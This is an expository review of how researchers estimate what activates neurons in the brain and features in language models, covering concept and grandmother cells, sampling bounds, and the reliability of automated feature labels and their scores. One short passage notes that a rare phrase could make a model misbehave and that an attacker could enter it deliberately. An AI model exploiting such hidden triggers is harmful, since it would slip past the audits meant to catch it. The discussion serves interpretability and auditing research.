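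A neuron's response can depend on the task as well as the picture. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* reports that 33 of 61 concept cells also responded to other pictures when the patient had to compare them with the cell's preferred one. These responses came about 400 milliseconds later than the usual ones. Researchers would not see them in a session where patients only look at pictures.

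### From 100 pictures to a probability

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things a cell would respond to if an experimenter could show all of them. Let $a$ be the fraction of things that activate the cell. The experimenter shows pictures of $S$ random things and counts $k$ responses. For a given $a$, the probability of that count follows the binomial distribution:

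$$P(k \mid a) = \binom{S}{k} a^k (1-a)^{S-k}.$$

Waydo and colleagues started from a flat prior, which treats every value of $a$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the recording. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the binomial probability and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the posterior, which shows how plausible each value of $a$ is after the recording:

$$p(a \mid k) = (S+1)\binom{S}{k} a^k (1-a)^{S-k}.$$

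Its mean is $(k+1)/(S+2)$.

If a cell responds to none of 100 pictures, the mean of $a$ is 1/102, or about 1%. The probability that $a$ is larger than some value $x$ is $(1-x)^{101}$, which falls to 5% at $x = 2.9\%$, so the experimenter can be 95% sure that the cell responds to less than 2.9% of things. If the person recognizes 20,000 things, the cell could still respond to more than 500 of them. If the cell responds to one picture in 100, the mean is about 2%, or roughly 400 of the 20,000 things, and the 95% upper bound is 4.6%.

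These figures depend heavily on the prior. A flat prior assigns almost no probability to a cell responding to only one thing in 20,000. If the experimenter instead gives equal weight to each tenfold range of $a$, from 1 in 20,000 up to 1, the mean for the cell with no responses falls from 1% to 0.2%. One hundred pictures are too few to settle which prior is better.

Waydo and colleagues dealt with this by pooling 1,425 units from 34 sessions. A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or about 3,700 tests, enough to outweigh the prior if all the units share the same $a$. The average estimate of $a$ was 0.54%. For a person who recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, that means each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

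The calculation treats each response as yes or no, so the estimate depends on the threshold for counting a response. Waydo and colleagues set the threshold at five standard deviations above baseline firing. Lowering it to three more than doubled the estimate, to 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues also assumed that responses to different pictures are independent, which De Falco and colleagues' results contradict for associated pictures.

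Biases could push the estimate in either direction. The pictures showed people and places that the patients knew well, which probably produced more responses than random things would have. Researchers also don't record silent cells, which pushes the estimate up. In the rat hippocampus, as many as 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers usually identify only one to five units per electrode. Some recorded units, however, may have nothing to do with recognizing things, and including them lowers the estimate. Waydo and colleagues think this bias is small and treat their result as an upper bound, but leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%, which is not a negligible increase.

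The estimate of 50 to 150 things is less certain than the percentage. Waydo and colleagues suggest that these cells may represent only a few hundred currently relevant things, in which case a cell that responds to 0.54% of them would respond to only one or two.

### One average for two kinds of cell

The assumption that all units share one value of $a$ is the most problematic. If $a$ were 0.54% for every unit, a typical session should have had 15.9 responsive units, but the average was 7.9. An average of 16.4 pictures produced a response, close to the predicted 17.9. So fewer units responded than expected, and each responded to more pictures than expected.

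Magyar and Collins (2014) tested the assumption in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, using a published set of 1,194 hippocampal units, each tested with about 97 pictures. They compared a model in which every unit has the same $a$ with one with two groups of units. The expected numbers below are calculated from their fitted values.

| Pictures that activated the unit | Units recorded | Expected with one shared $a$ | Expected with two groups |
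|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 18 |

A model in which every unit responds to the same fraction of things predicts too few silent units and almost no units with four or more responses. In the two-group model, about 6% of the units respond to 2.6% of things and the other 94% respond to 0.1%. For a person who recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, a unit in the small group would respond to 260 to 780 of them and a unit in the large group to 10 to 30. Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 50 to 150 things per unit falls between these ranges and may describe very few neurons.

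Under the fitted model, about seven in eight units that responded to exactly one picture belong to the nearly silent group. The best guess for such a unit is therefore 10 to 30 triggers, compared with 400 under the flat prior. That is still too many to justify labeling the unit with one person's name.

The data don't establish exactly two groups, since a smooth range of values could probably fit as well. The model also fits the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, but it fits the parahippocampal cortex poorly. Some recorded units combine the pulses of several neurons, and Magyar and Collins found that allowing for this made most single neurons look even more selective.

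Another calculation avoids assuming any number of groups. Ecologists use it to estimate how many unseen species a second survey would find. If $n_k$ is the number of units that responded to $k$ pictures, the number of silent units that would respond to a second, equally large set of pictures is about

$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4 + \dots$$

For the hippocampal data this comes to 97, and the two-group model gives 99. More than 900 of the 1,194 units would therefore stay silent after nearly 200 pictures. The formula assumes that the experimenter chooses the second set in the same way as the first, and it becomes unreliable when the second set is much larger than the first.

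*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* also notes that any unresponsive unit in its recordings might have qualified as a concept cell if the researchers had shown the right concept.

Researchers can also miss a response that occurred. A wire in the brain picks up pulses from several neurons, and software has to separate them by shape. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one wire recorded 17,439 pulses in 16 minutes. About 1% of them came from a neuron that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal. The researchers could see the response only after they separated that neuron's pulses from the rest.

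### The dispute over grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that represents one particular thing, such as your grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969. Most neuroscientists came to believe that the brain represents each thing by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many patterns. Barwich thinks the field mostly forgot the idea of grandmother cells without disproving it.

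Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, defended the idea of grandmother cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He thinks critics usually attack a version that nobody holds, in which the brain has a cell for every possible face or scene. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he restricts the claim to familiar things. In his account, a cell responds most strongly to one familiar person, object or word and may respond more weakly to similar ones, and the brain recognizes that thing when the cell's firing passes a threshold.

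Under this definition, a cell can respond to a second input, or even have an estimated 50 to 150 triggers, and still be a grandmother cell. In *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (2017), Bowers describes a test on a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. Each unit responded to about 50 words. The DOG unit, for example, was also active above baseline for LOG, FOG and JOG. The model represents each word with its own unit by design, so a count of triggers cannot rule out this kind of representation.

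That is a fair objection to using Waydo and colleagues' estimate as a refutation, but the similar numbers are weak evidence that the brain works like the reading model. The model's count includes any activity above baseline, while Waydo and colleagues required a rise of five standard deviations. The reading units also responded to words that look alike, while concept cells tend to respond to people and things the patient associates with each other.

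Bowers also sees coverage bias in a 2017 experiment by Chang and Tsao, which found no cells in monkeys' visual cortex that responded to just one human face. The monkeys didn't know the people in the pictures, and his theory predicts such cells only for familiar faces. He and two colleagues made the same argument in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

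In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) reply to Bowers that real recordings make it hard to tell grandmother cells from other kinds of representation. They place these kinds of representation on one continuum and suggest measuring how sparse the responses are instead of choosing between them. They also doubt that the whole brain uses a single scheme, since early sensory areas seem to spread information over many more cells than later areas.

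Their approach is more useful for labelling, because an experimenter can estimate how often a unit responds but can never test every input to prove that it responds to only one thing. But the strictest version of the grandmother-cell idea does make a testable prediction. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* points out that researchers find highly selective cells more often than this version predicts. If each of the 1,194 hippocampal units responded to one of 10,000 things, about 12 of them should have responded to the 97 pictures, but 175 did. Researchers choose familiar pictures, and familiar things probably have more cells than average, but the pictured things would need about 15 times as many to explain this result. Also, 62 units responded to more than one picture, which the strict version doesn't allow.

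### Whether a much better stimulus is likely to exist

Counting responses as yes or no works fairly well for concept cells, which are nearly silent most of the time. But many cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex respond to most pictures to some degree. For these cells, the experimenter wants to know whether an untried picture would produce a much stronger response than any shown so far. If one would, a label based on the top-activating examples could be wrong.

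Lehky and colleagues estimated this from their recordings of 674 neurons and 806 photographs. They used a method that insurers use to estimate the size of rare disasters from the largest ones on record. For each neuron, they took the strongest 10% of responses and fitted a curve to how quickly stronger ones became rarer. If $\theta$ is the level that 10% of responses exceed, the fraction of those that also exceed $x$ is

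$$P(r > x \mid r > \theta) = \left(1 + k\,\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}.$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets the scale, and the tail index $k$ describes how quickly the strongest responses become rarer. If $k$ is negative, the tail is light and responses cannot exceed $\theta - \sigma/k$. If $k$ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If $k$ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far stronger responses continue to appear as the set grows. Suppose $\theta$ is 20 pulses per second and $\sigma$ is 10.

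| Tail index $k$ | Level exceeded by 1 picture in 806 | Level exceeded by 1 picture in 80,600 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 40 | 43 |
| 0 | 64 | 110 |
| 0.24 | 98 | 339 |

The average tail index for single neurons was −0.43. At that value, showing 100 times as many pictures would raise the strongest response in this example only from about 40 to 43 pulses per second. Lehky and colleagues conclude that the feature each neuron prefers is simple enough to appear in a modest set of pictures. On average, the response to the second-best picture was 89% as strong as the response to the best one, which they count as evidence against grandmother cells. However, a few neurons had positive tail indices, so a particular neuron may have no upper limit on its response.

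Lehky and colleagues found that the responses of all the neurons to one picture had a heavier tail than the responses of one neuron to all the pictures. After they subtracted each neuron's baseline, the average tail index was 0.24. An experimenter who keeps recording from new neurons should therefore keep finding ones that respond much more strongly to a given picture, whereas showing more pictures to the same neuron soon stops turning up much stronger responses.

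The estimate applies only to more pictures of the same kind, here isolated objects on a grey background. For example, in a large collection of street portraits where no face scores above 0.8 for roundness or 0.7 for warmth, the unit that responds to round, warm-coloured things never activates above 5.6. The fitted curve would put the maximum near 5.6, but an orange would still produce an activation of 9.0.

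The method can also fail if the strong responses come from a separate, very rare group of inputs. A concept cell tested without its preferred person would produce only a few stray pulses, and a curve fitted to those could not predict its response to that person. Lehky and colleagues would have missed any cell that was silent at rest and did not respond to the pictures they used to search for neurons. They expect few such cells because the distribution of selectivity in their data has a single peak, with no second one at the selective end. That is reasonable evidence for inferotemporal cortex, but cells that the search cannot detect would be missing from the data and so could not produce a second peak.

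### Rare triggers in a network's text

Researchers can test a language model's features on millions of tokens, but some triggers are too rare even for that. Suppose a feature responds to something that occurs on average once in every 10 million tokens, and that each occurrence is independent of the others. The probability that a corpus of 10 million tokens contains none is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{10^7} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

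| Corpus size in tokens | Expected occurrences | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 30 million | 3 | 5% |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |

One occurrence is rarely enough to write a good label. To be 95% sure of finding at least ten occurrences, a researcher would need about 157 million tokens.

The problem is worse in real text because occurrences come in clumps, so the number of separate documents matters more than the number of tokens. A rare chemical name may appear ten times in one article and then not again for a long time. If the average is still one occurrence per 10 million tokens, there is only one such article per 100 million tokens. A corpus of 10 million tokens would then miss the name about 90% of the time.

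If a feature is never active in $n$ independent tokens, the researcher can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about $3/n$ of such tokens. For 10 million tokens, the bound is three in 10 million. At that rate, a service that processes 100 billion tokens of similar text a day would activate the feature about 30,000 times a day.

A random sample can bound how often a feature is active, but it can't show which triggers are missing, how strongly they would activate the feature, or whether they would fit its label. A feature labelled "cooking" based on 10 million tokens of web text might also respond to one dangerous instruction that the sample didn't include.

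The bound applies only to text drawn from the same source, so it doesn't cover inputs that someone chooses deliberately. If a certain phrase makes a model misbehave, an attacker who knows the phrase can enter it every time, however rare it is in ordinary text.

### Features that are never active on the probe set

Researchers often call a feature dead if it is never active on a large sample of text. Some dead features may be leftovers from training that no ordinary input can activate, but a count of zero can't distinguish these from working features whose triggers may simply be missing from the sample.

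The text used to train the autoencoder can help distinguish them. The smaller dictionaries in Google's Gemma Scope were trained on 4 billion tokens. A trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have appeared about 400 times in that text, but would be absent from a probe set of 10 million tokens more than a third of the time. If researchers record when each feature was last active in training, they can go back to that text to find examples. Neuroscientists have no such record of what a patient's silent neurons responded to.

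Large dictionaries make this a common problem. Suppose a dictionary has 262,144 features, and each has a trigger that occurs on average three times in 10 million tokens. About 5% of the features, or 13,000, would be silent on a sample of that size. The ecologists' formula can estimate how many of these a second sample would activate from the number of features active in exactly one document, exactly two, and so on. Documents are a better unit than tokens because occurrences of a trigger clump together.

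If the formula predicts many new active features, adding more of the same text is worthwhile. If it predicts few, the remaining features may be dead, or their triggers may be extremely rare in that kind of text. Trying a different source would then be more useful than doubling the sample again.

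## Choosing the examples a labelling model sees and scoring its label

Even if a probe set contains everything that activates a feature, the model that writes the label sees only a handful of excerpts from it. Researchers choose those excerpts and then check the label, usually by having another language model score it. The choice of excerpts affects both the label and its score, and a label can score well for reasons that have little to do with the feature.

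### How a feature gets its label and its score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automated method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each label from the neuron's top-activating excerpts, a procedure that is still common. To test a label, they gave a scoring model the label and some other excerpts, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation at each token.

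The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if the label predicts the activations perfectly and 0 if it is no help. Bills and colleagues found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, or about one neuron in 300.

Simulation is slow because the scoring model has to produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed scores that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. For **detection**, the scoring model receives a mixture of excerpts that activate the feature and excerpts that don't, and classifies each by whether it fits the label. For **fuzzing**, it receives activating excerpts with some words highlighted, and classifies each by whether the label describes the highlighted words. Kim and colleagues point out that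 a label that captures the general context but misses the specific words will score well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

Researchers often convert the answers to a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With yes-or-no answers, the detection score is

$$\text{detection} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + A - B),$$

where $A$ is the share of activating excerpts that the scoring model matches to the label and $B$ is the share of inactive excerpts that it matches. If it matches 8 of 10 activating excerpts and 1 of 10 inactive ones, the label scores 0.85.

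Researchers have since changed most of the original choices. For example, in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect AI-written text using only features with trustworthy labels. They sorted documents into groups by how strongly each one activated a feature, and added a group that didn't activate it at all. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, read 10 documents from across the groups and wrote a label of at most 20 words. The same model then read the label and 50 documents, and guessed which group each document came from. The score was the rank correlation between the guessed and true groups.

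### Strongest examples or a range of activation levels

Suppose a feature responds to words that express doubt, with an activation of 10 for "allegedly", 6 for "reportedly" and 3 for "perhaps". In a large corpus, the ten strongest excerpts will all contain "allegedly", and most of them will be crime reports. The labelling model will probably write "the word allegedly" or "criminal accusations", and both labels are too narrow. If the researcher also tests the label on the strongest excerpts, the scoring model never sees "perhaps", so the label gets a high score.

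The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the activating excerpts into groups by activation strength and takes some from each. Kim and colleagues, for example, take five excerpts from each of four groups. The examples given to the labelling model can then show that "perhaps" activates the feature too.

However, weak activations often come from partial matches, and the labelling model has to find a description that covers these as well as the clear cases. If the excerpts include "allegedly", "perhaps" and a weak response to "officials said", it might write "journalistic language", which covers them all but is far too broad. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paulo and colleagues found this kind of trade-off. The strongest examples gave concise, specific labels that missed the rest of the feature's range, while stratified sampling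 could give labels that were too broad. Showing the model more examples raised scores slightly, but perhaps only because the labels became more general.

A label can also be too broad because the labelling model never saw the contexts where the feature is inactive. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only when the word follows "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the corpus, the label will probably be just "Tom". That label will also get a perfect score, because the test documents come from the same corpus.

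Dugan and colleagues say that such labels have high recall and low precision, treating the label as a detector of the feature's activity. If the feature is the detector, as elsewhere in this discussion of selectivity, the same fault appears as high precision and a low hit rate. Everything that activates the feature contains "Tom", but most mentions of "Tom" don't activate it.

To see how often labels were too broad, the researchers had language models turn some of their labels into text-search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half of the labels were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, but it suggests that a label can pass a modern scoring procedure and still describe much more text than the feature responds to.

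Van der Ben and colleagues' results show how much scores can change with the range of excerpts. In one experiment they used the ten excerpts that activated each feature most. In another they drew ten at random from the top 100, and repeated this five times. Besides the three scores above, they measured **purity**. To measure it, a model rates how clearly each text expresses the labelled concept, and purity is high if the texts that express the concept are the ones that activate the feature most. The table gives averages for features of the small language model Pythia 160M on text from the Pile.

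| Score | Ten strongest excerpts | Ten from the strongest 100, lowest to highest of five draws |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.705 | −0.124 to 0.522 |
| Detection | 0.655 | 0.611 to 0.629 |
| Fuzzing | 0.559 | 0.534 to 0.543 |
| Purity | 0.628 | 0.302 to 0.623 |

Every average was lower with the wider range, but the labels may not have been worse, because the test excerpts probably became harder too. A researcher who reports only results on the strongest excerpts will get the highest scores, so papers that sample differently are hard to compare.

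The labelling model also matters. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, compared labels that three models had written for Neuronpedia, a public database of features, with labels from a model they had trained. For the generative score, another model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. The input score measures how accurately the label describes the inputs that activate the feature. The table shows both scores, in per cent, for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

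| Labels written by | Generative score | Input score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 and 28 | 63 and 70 |
| GPT-5 | 39 and 49 | 77 and 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 and 49 | 71 and 86 |
| SAEExplainer | 46 and 55 | 77 and 84 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger model nearly doubled the generative score. SAEExplainer's lead on that score is less impressive, because it receives the feature's direction instead of examples and because He and colleagues trained it to prefer labels whose generated texts activate the feature, which is very close to what the score measures. On the input score, it is about level with GPT-5.

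In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave a feature a vague label, coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions, and a text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and several of its components. A text based on that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the previous recorded maximum of 80.6.

### How much each choice changes the score

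Van der Ben and colleagues set out to measure whether scores depend more on the feature or on the procedure. They used autoencoders for Pythia 160M and for Apertus 8B, a larger multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied one choice at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, another collection of web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each.
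- **Example draw:** five random sets of ten excerpts from the strongest 100.
- **Labelling model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases.
- **Autoencoder design:** three designs, two of them closely related.

Gemini Flash scored all the labels. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. Each cell gives the percentage for Pythia, then for Apertus.

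| Score | Corpus | Example draw | Labelling model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The corpus alone mattered more than the autoencoder design for every score and both models. Researchers often use these scores to argue that a new design has more interpretable features, but that argument is weak if the papers used different corpora. The exact percentages are less certain. The paper's text gives 59% for the effect of the draw on simulation with Pythia, but its table gives 50%. The shares for each score also add up to about 100%, so they leave out real differences between features.

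The small effect of the labelling model probably won't hold generally. Van der Ben and colleagues deliberately chose two models of similar ability, whereas He and colleagues found large differences between GPT-4o-mini and stronger models.

To include the differences between features, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

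Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means each feature always gets the same score. They call an ICC below 0.5 poor. The estimates for Pythia and Apertus were as follows.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
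| Example draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores were fairly steady when only the wording changed. They were unreliable when the test excerpts changed. One feature of Pythia got nearly identical labels from all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the labels with each other therefore won't reveal this variation in scores.

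The small size of the tests explains much of this. Each detection score came from ten activating excerpts and ten inactive ones. Even if every feature had the same true score of about 0.62, the random choice of excerpts would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 between features. The actual standard deviation in the five draws was 0.05 to 0.06. The features' scores therefore differed no more than they would by chance, so no measure of reliability could have come out high. Testing each label on a few hundred excerpts might give a much better result.

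Simulation may have been even noisier. In the prompt they print, van der Ben and colleagues ask for one number per text instead of one per token, so each score may be a correlation across only ten or twenty pairs of numbers. A correlation across 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23.

The average simulation score for Pythia was 0.52 in one of the five draws and −0.12 in another. With 239 features, averages from independent random draws should differ by only a few hundredths. Something must have raised or lowered the scores of many features together, perhaps because the same random numbers picked excerpts of the same rank for every feature. The simulation figures may therefore overstate how much the choice of examples matters in other laboratories.

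These faults affect individual features more than averages. The average detection score barely changed between draws, but an auditor looking for the ten most reliably labelled features would get an almost entirely different list from each draw. For simulation, detection and purity, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as much as two random lists of ten from 250 features, which share 0.4 features on average. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten features stayed the same for simulation and detection in Apertus.

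Differences between corpora need more careful interpretation, because a feature for programming syntax should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both largely general web text, and their top-ten lists overlapped less than chance would predict. The corpus also determined which features the researchers could score. Of the 264 Apertus features active somewhere in the four corpora, only 130 had ten activating excerpts in at least one corpus.

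Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers name the corpus, the labelling model, the method of choosing examples and the number of draws, and report at least one measure of stability. Repeating the draws is the check that needs the fewest resources. Their five draws for Pythia took 5,970 calls to a language model.

### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

A low score can mean either that the labelling model described a good feature badly or that the feature has no simple description. Each problem needs a different fix. Kim and colleagues try to distinguish the two with DECODE, their tool for checking labels, which sorts features into five categories.

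| Category | What the researcher finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The label matches the examples | Keep the label |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | Write a new label with a better prompt |
| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic or tone | Write a new label with a better prompt |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Discard the feature |
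| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | Retrain the autoencoder |

Kim and colleagues apply this to 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. They first compare pairs of features that point in similar directions. Both features in one pair are active on tokens that begin with "sta". Either one might get a reasonable label and a good score by itself, so only comparing them can reveal that the boundary between them is arbitrary.

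For the remaining features, three language models each write a label, and DECODE measures how closely the labels agree. Llama 3.1 70B gives each label a detection score and a fuzzing score, and a third score compares the label's meaning with that of the excerpts. A researcher looks at 20 activating excerpts, ideally before reading the labels, and decides whether the labels have missed anything. A classifier trained on these decisions then sorts the features that nobody has inspected.

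The categories are useful, but they can only describe faults visible in the 20 excerpts. If the corpus lacks relevant inputs, a good feature can look like "noisy activation", and the researcher will then discard it. Agreement between the labelling models doesn't guard against this, since they would all be missing the same inputs.

### Testing a label on the inputs that produced it

In neuroscience, using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 42% of them, at least one analysis selected data and then measured an effect without independent data. Another 14% gave too little information to tell.

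Selecting pictures by the responses they produced can create an apparent preference from noise. Suppose a neuron's firing varies at random, regardless of the picture shown. An experimenter shows it 100 pictures once each and picks the ten with the strongest responses. Their average response will be about 1.7 standard deviations above the neuron's mean. The experimenter could name whatever the ten pictures have in common and report a strong preference for it. If the experimenter showed the same ten pictures again, the preference would disappear.

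A frozen network has no such noise, but a label can still fit chance patterns in a small sample. Suppose a labelling model tests 1,000 properties that are unrelated to a feature, each present in half of all texts, independently of the others. It picks the property that best separates ten activating texts from ten inactive ones. There is a 72% chance that at least one property will sort 17 or more of the 20 texts correctly. A label based on that property would be at least 85% accurate on those texts but only 50% accurate on new ones.

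Kriegeskorte and colleagues' remedy is to test on independent data. For labels, this means the scoring model should read excerpts the labelling model never saw. The excerpts should also come from different documents, because two passages from one article often share a topic, an author and even whole phrases.

Published descriptions can leave it unclear whether researchers scored labels on different excerpts from the ones used to write them. Van der Ben and colleagues say that they scored labels on held-out text, but they describe both the excerpts used to write labels and the activating excerpts in the detection test as the ten that activate the feature most. If these were the same ten, the detection scores were circular.

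Choosing features by their labels' scores is another form of circularity. Dugan and colleagues kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7 on 50 documents. A label that would score 0.6 on an unlimited number of documents has roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing by luck, so the average score of the chosen labels will be too high. Dugan and colleagues could correct this by scoring the chosen labels again on new documents.

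Testing a label like "Tom" on separate inputs from the same corpus still can't show that the label is wrong, unless the researcher also includes inputs that resemble the active ones but don't activate the neuron or feature.

### Scores that meaningless labels and features can reach

A detection score of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad label would have scored. One way to find out is to swap labels between features and score them again. If the wrong labels score 0.5, the test at least distinguishes the right label from an arbitrary one.

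Swapping labels between similar features is a much harder test than swapping them at random. Suppose one feature responds to the names of chemical compounds and another to reaction temperatures, and the inactive excerpts come from ordinary web pages. Even with the label "reaction temperatures" on the compound feature, the scoring model could pick out the chemistry passages and give the wrong label a high score. If the right label scores 0.95 and the swapped one 0.90, nearly all of the score comes from recognizing chemistry.

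Other controls replace the feature instead of the label. People found patterns among the top sentences for random directions in BERT as often as for its neurons, and automated scores have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who restricted what autoencoders could learn during training. They froze the feature directions at their random starting values in some, froze the part that computes the activations in others, and let the directions move only slightly in the rest. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

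These features were not completely random, because training could still adjust the other parts of the autoencoder. But if autoencoders can score 0.87 with directions that have barely moved, a score of 0.90 is very weak evidence that training found the network's own features.

The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 may also be hard to measure. Shi and colleagues report that David Chanin (2026) repeated several evaluations on the same autoencoders to see how much the scores varied by chance. Automated interpretability had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8. The best measure Chanin tested, which checks whether a few features are enough to recognize a named concept, had a ratio of 5.4 to 6.6. If two autoencoders were each evaluated once, their scores had to differ by about four times the standard deviation of repeated scores for the difference to be reliable.

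In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing about language, but their features got automated scores similar to those from trained models. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word. The label "the word Tuesday" may then be correct and deserve its high score, but the score doesn't show that the network learned anything about Tuesdays.

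A test with known answers can distinguish trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on networks trained to predict chess moves. The researchers knew the position of every piece, so they could check whether features corresponded to facts about the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 for the trained network and 0.11 for a random one. When the researchers used the features to reconstruct the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

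Ordinary text has no such answer key, but researchers can still test whether a label describes something that affects the model's output. Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite documents to remove the property named in a label while changing as little else as possible. They compared the effect on their AI-text detector with the effect of setting the feature to zero. For features with scores above 0.7, the two effects had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews, but only 0.41 to 0.62 on more varied text. In one set of 124 features from the peer-review detector, the correlation was 0.78 for the group with the lowest label scores and 0.87 for the group with the highest. This is some evidence that higher-scoring labels are better, but each group had only 20 to 44 features and the difference could be due to chance.

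## Retesting face cells with objects that are not faces

Neuroscientists have called some neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex "face cells" for more than forty years, so they have had much longer to test this label than the ones that researchers began using large language models to give network units in 2023. Since 2020, several groups have retested such neurons with pictures that the early experiments lacked. Their results at first weakened the case for the label, then partly restored it in 2026.

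### What qualifies a cell as a face cell

Rolls and Tovee, whose sparseness scores came up earlier, used a strict rule. They showed each neuron a standard set of faces and other things. If it responded to at least one face and to none of the other things, they tried 20 more non-faces, some of them real three-dimensional objects. The neuron counted as a face cell if its best face evoked more than twice the response of its best non-face:

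$$\max_{\text{faces}} r \;>\; 2 \max_{\text{non-faces}} r .$$

Suppose a cell counts as a face cell only if no non-face object evokes more than half of its response to its best face. Adding objects to the test can then only disqualify cells. If one object in 200 evokes more than half of a cell's response to its best face, the cell has an 80% chance of passing a test with 45 randomly chosen objects, but only a 0.1% chance of passing one with 1,392.

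Few of the 45 non-faces in Rolls and Tovee's main set were man-made objects, so the set probably had few clocks, which activate face cells moderately. Four of the scenes contained small figures of people, and some of the cells responded to those.

Many later researchers instead compare average responses, using a face selectivity index with the same formula as the class-conditional selectivity described earlier and faces as the category. A common threshold is 1/3, where the average response to faces is twice the average response to objects. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* applies this threshold to the units of image networks, using 50 faces and 50 objects.

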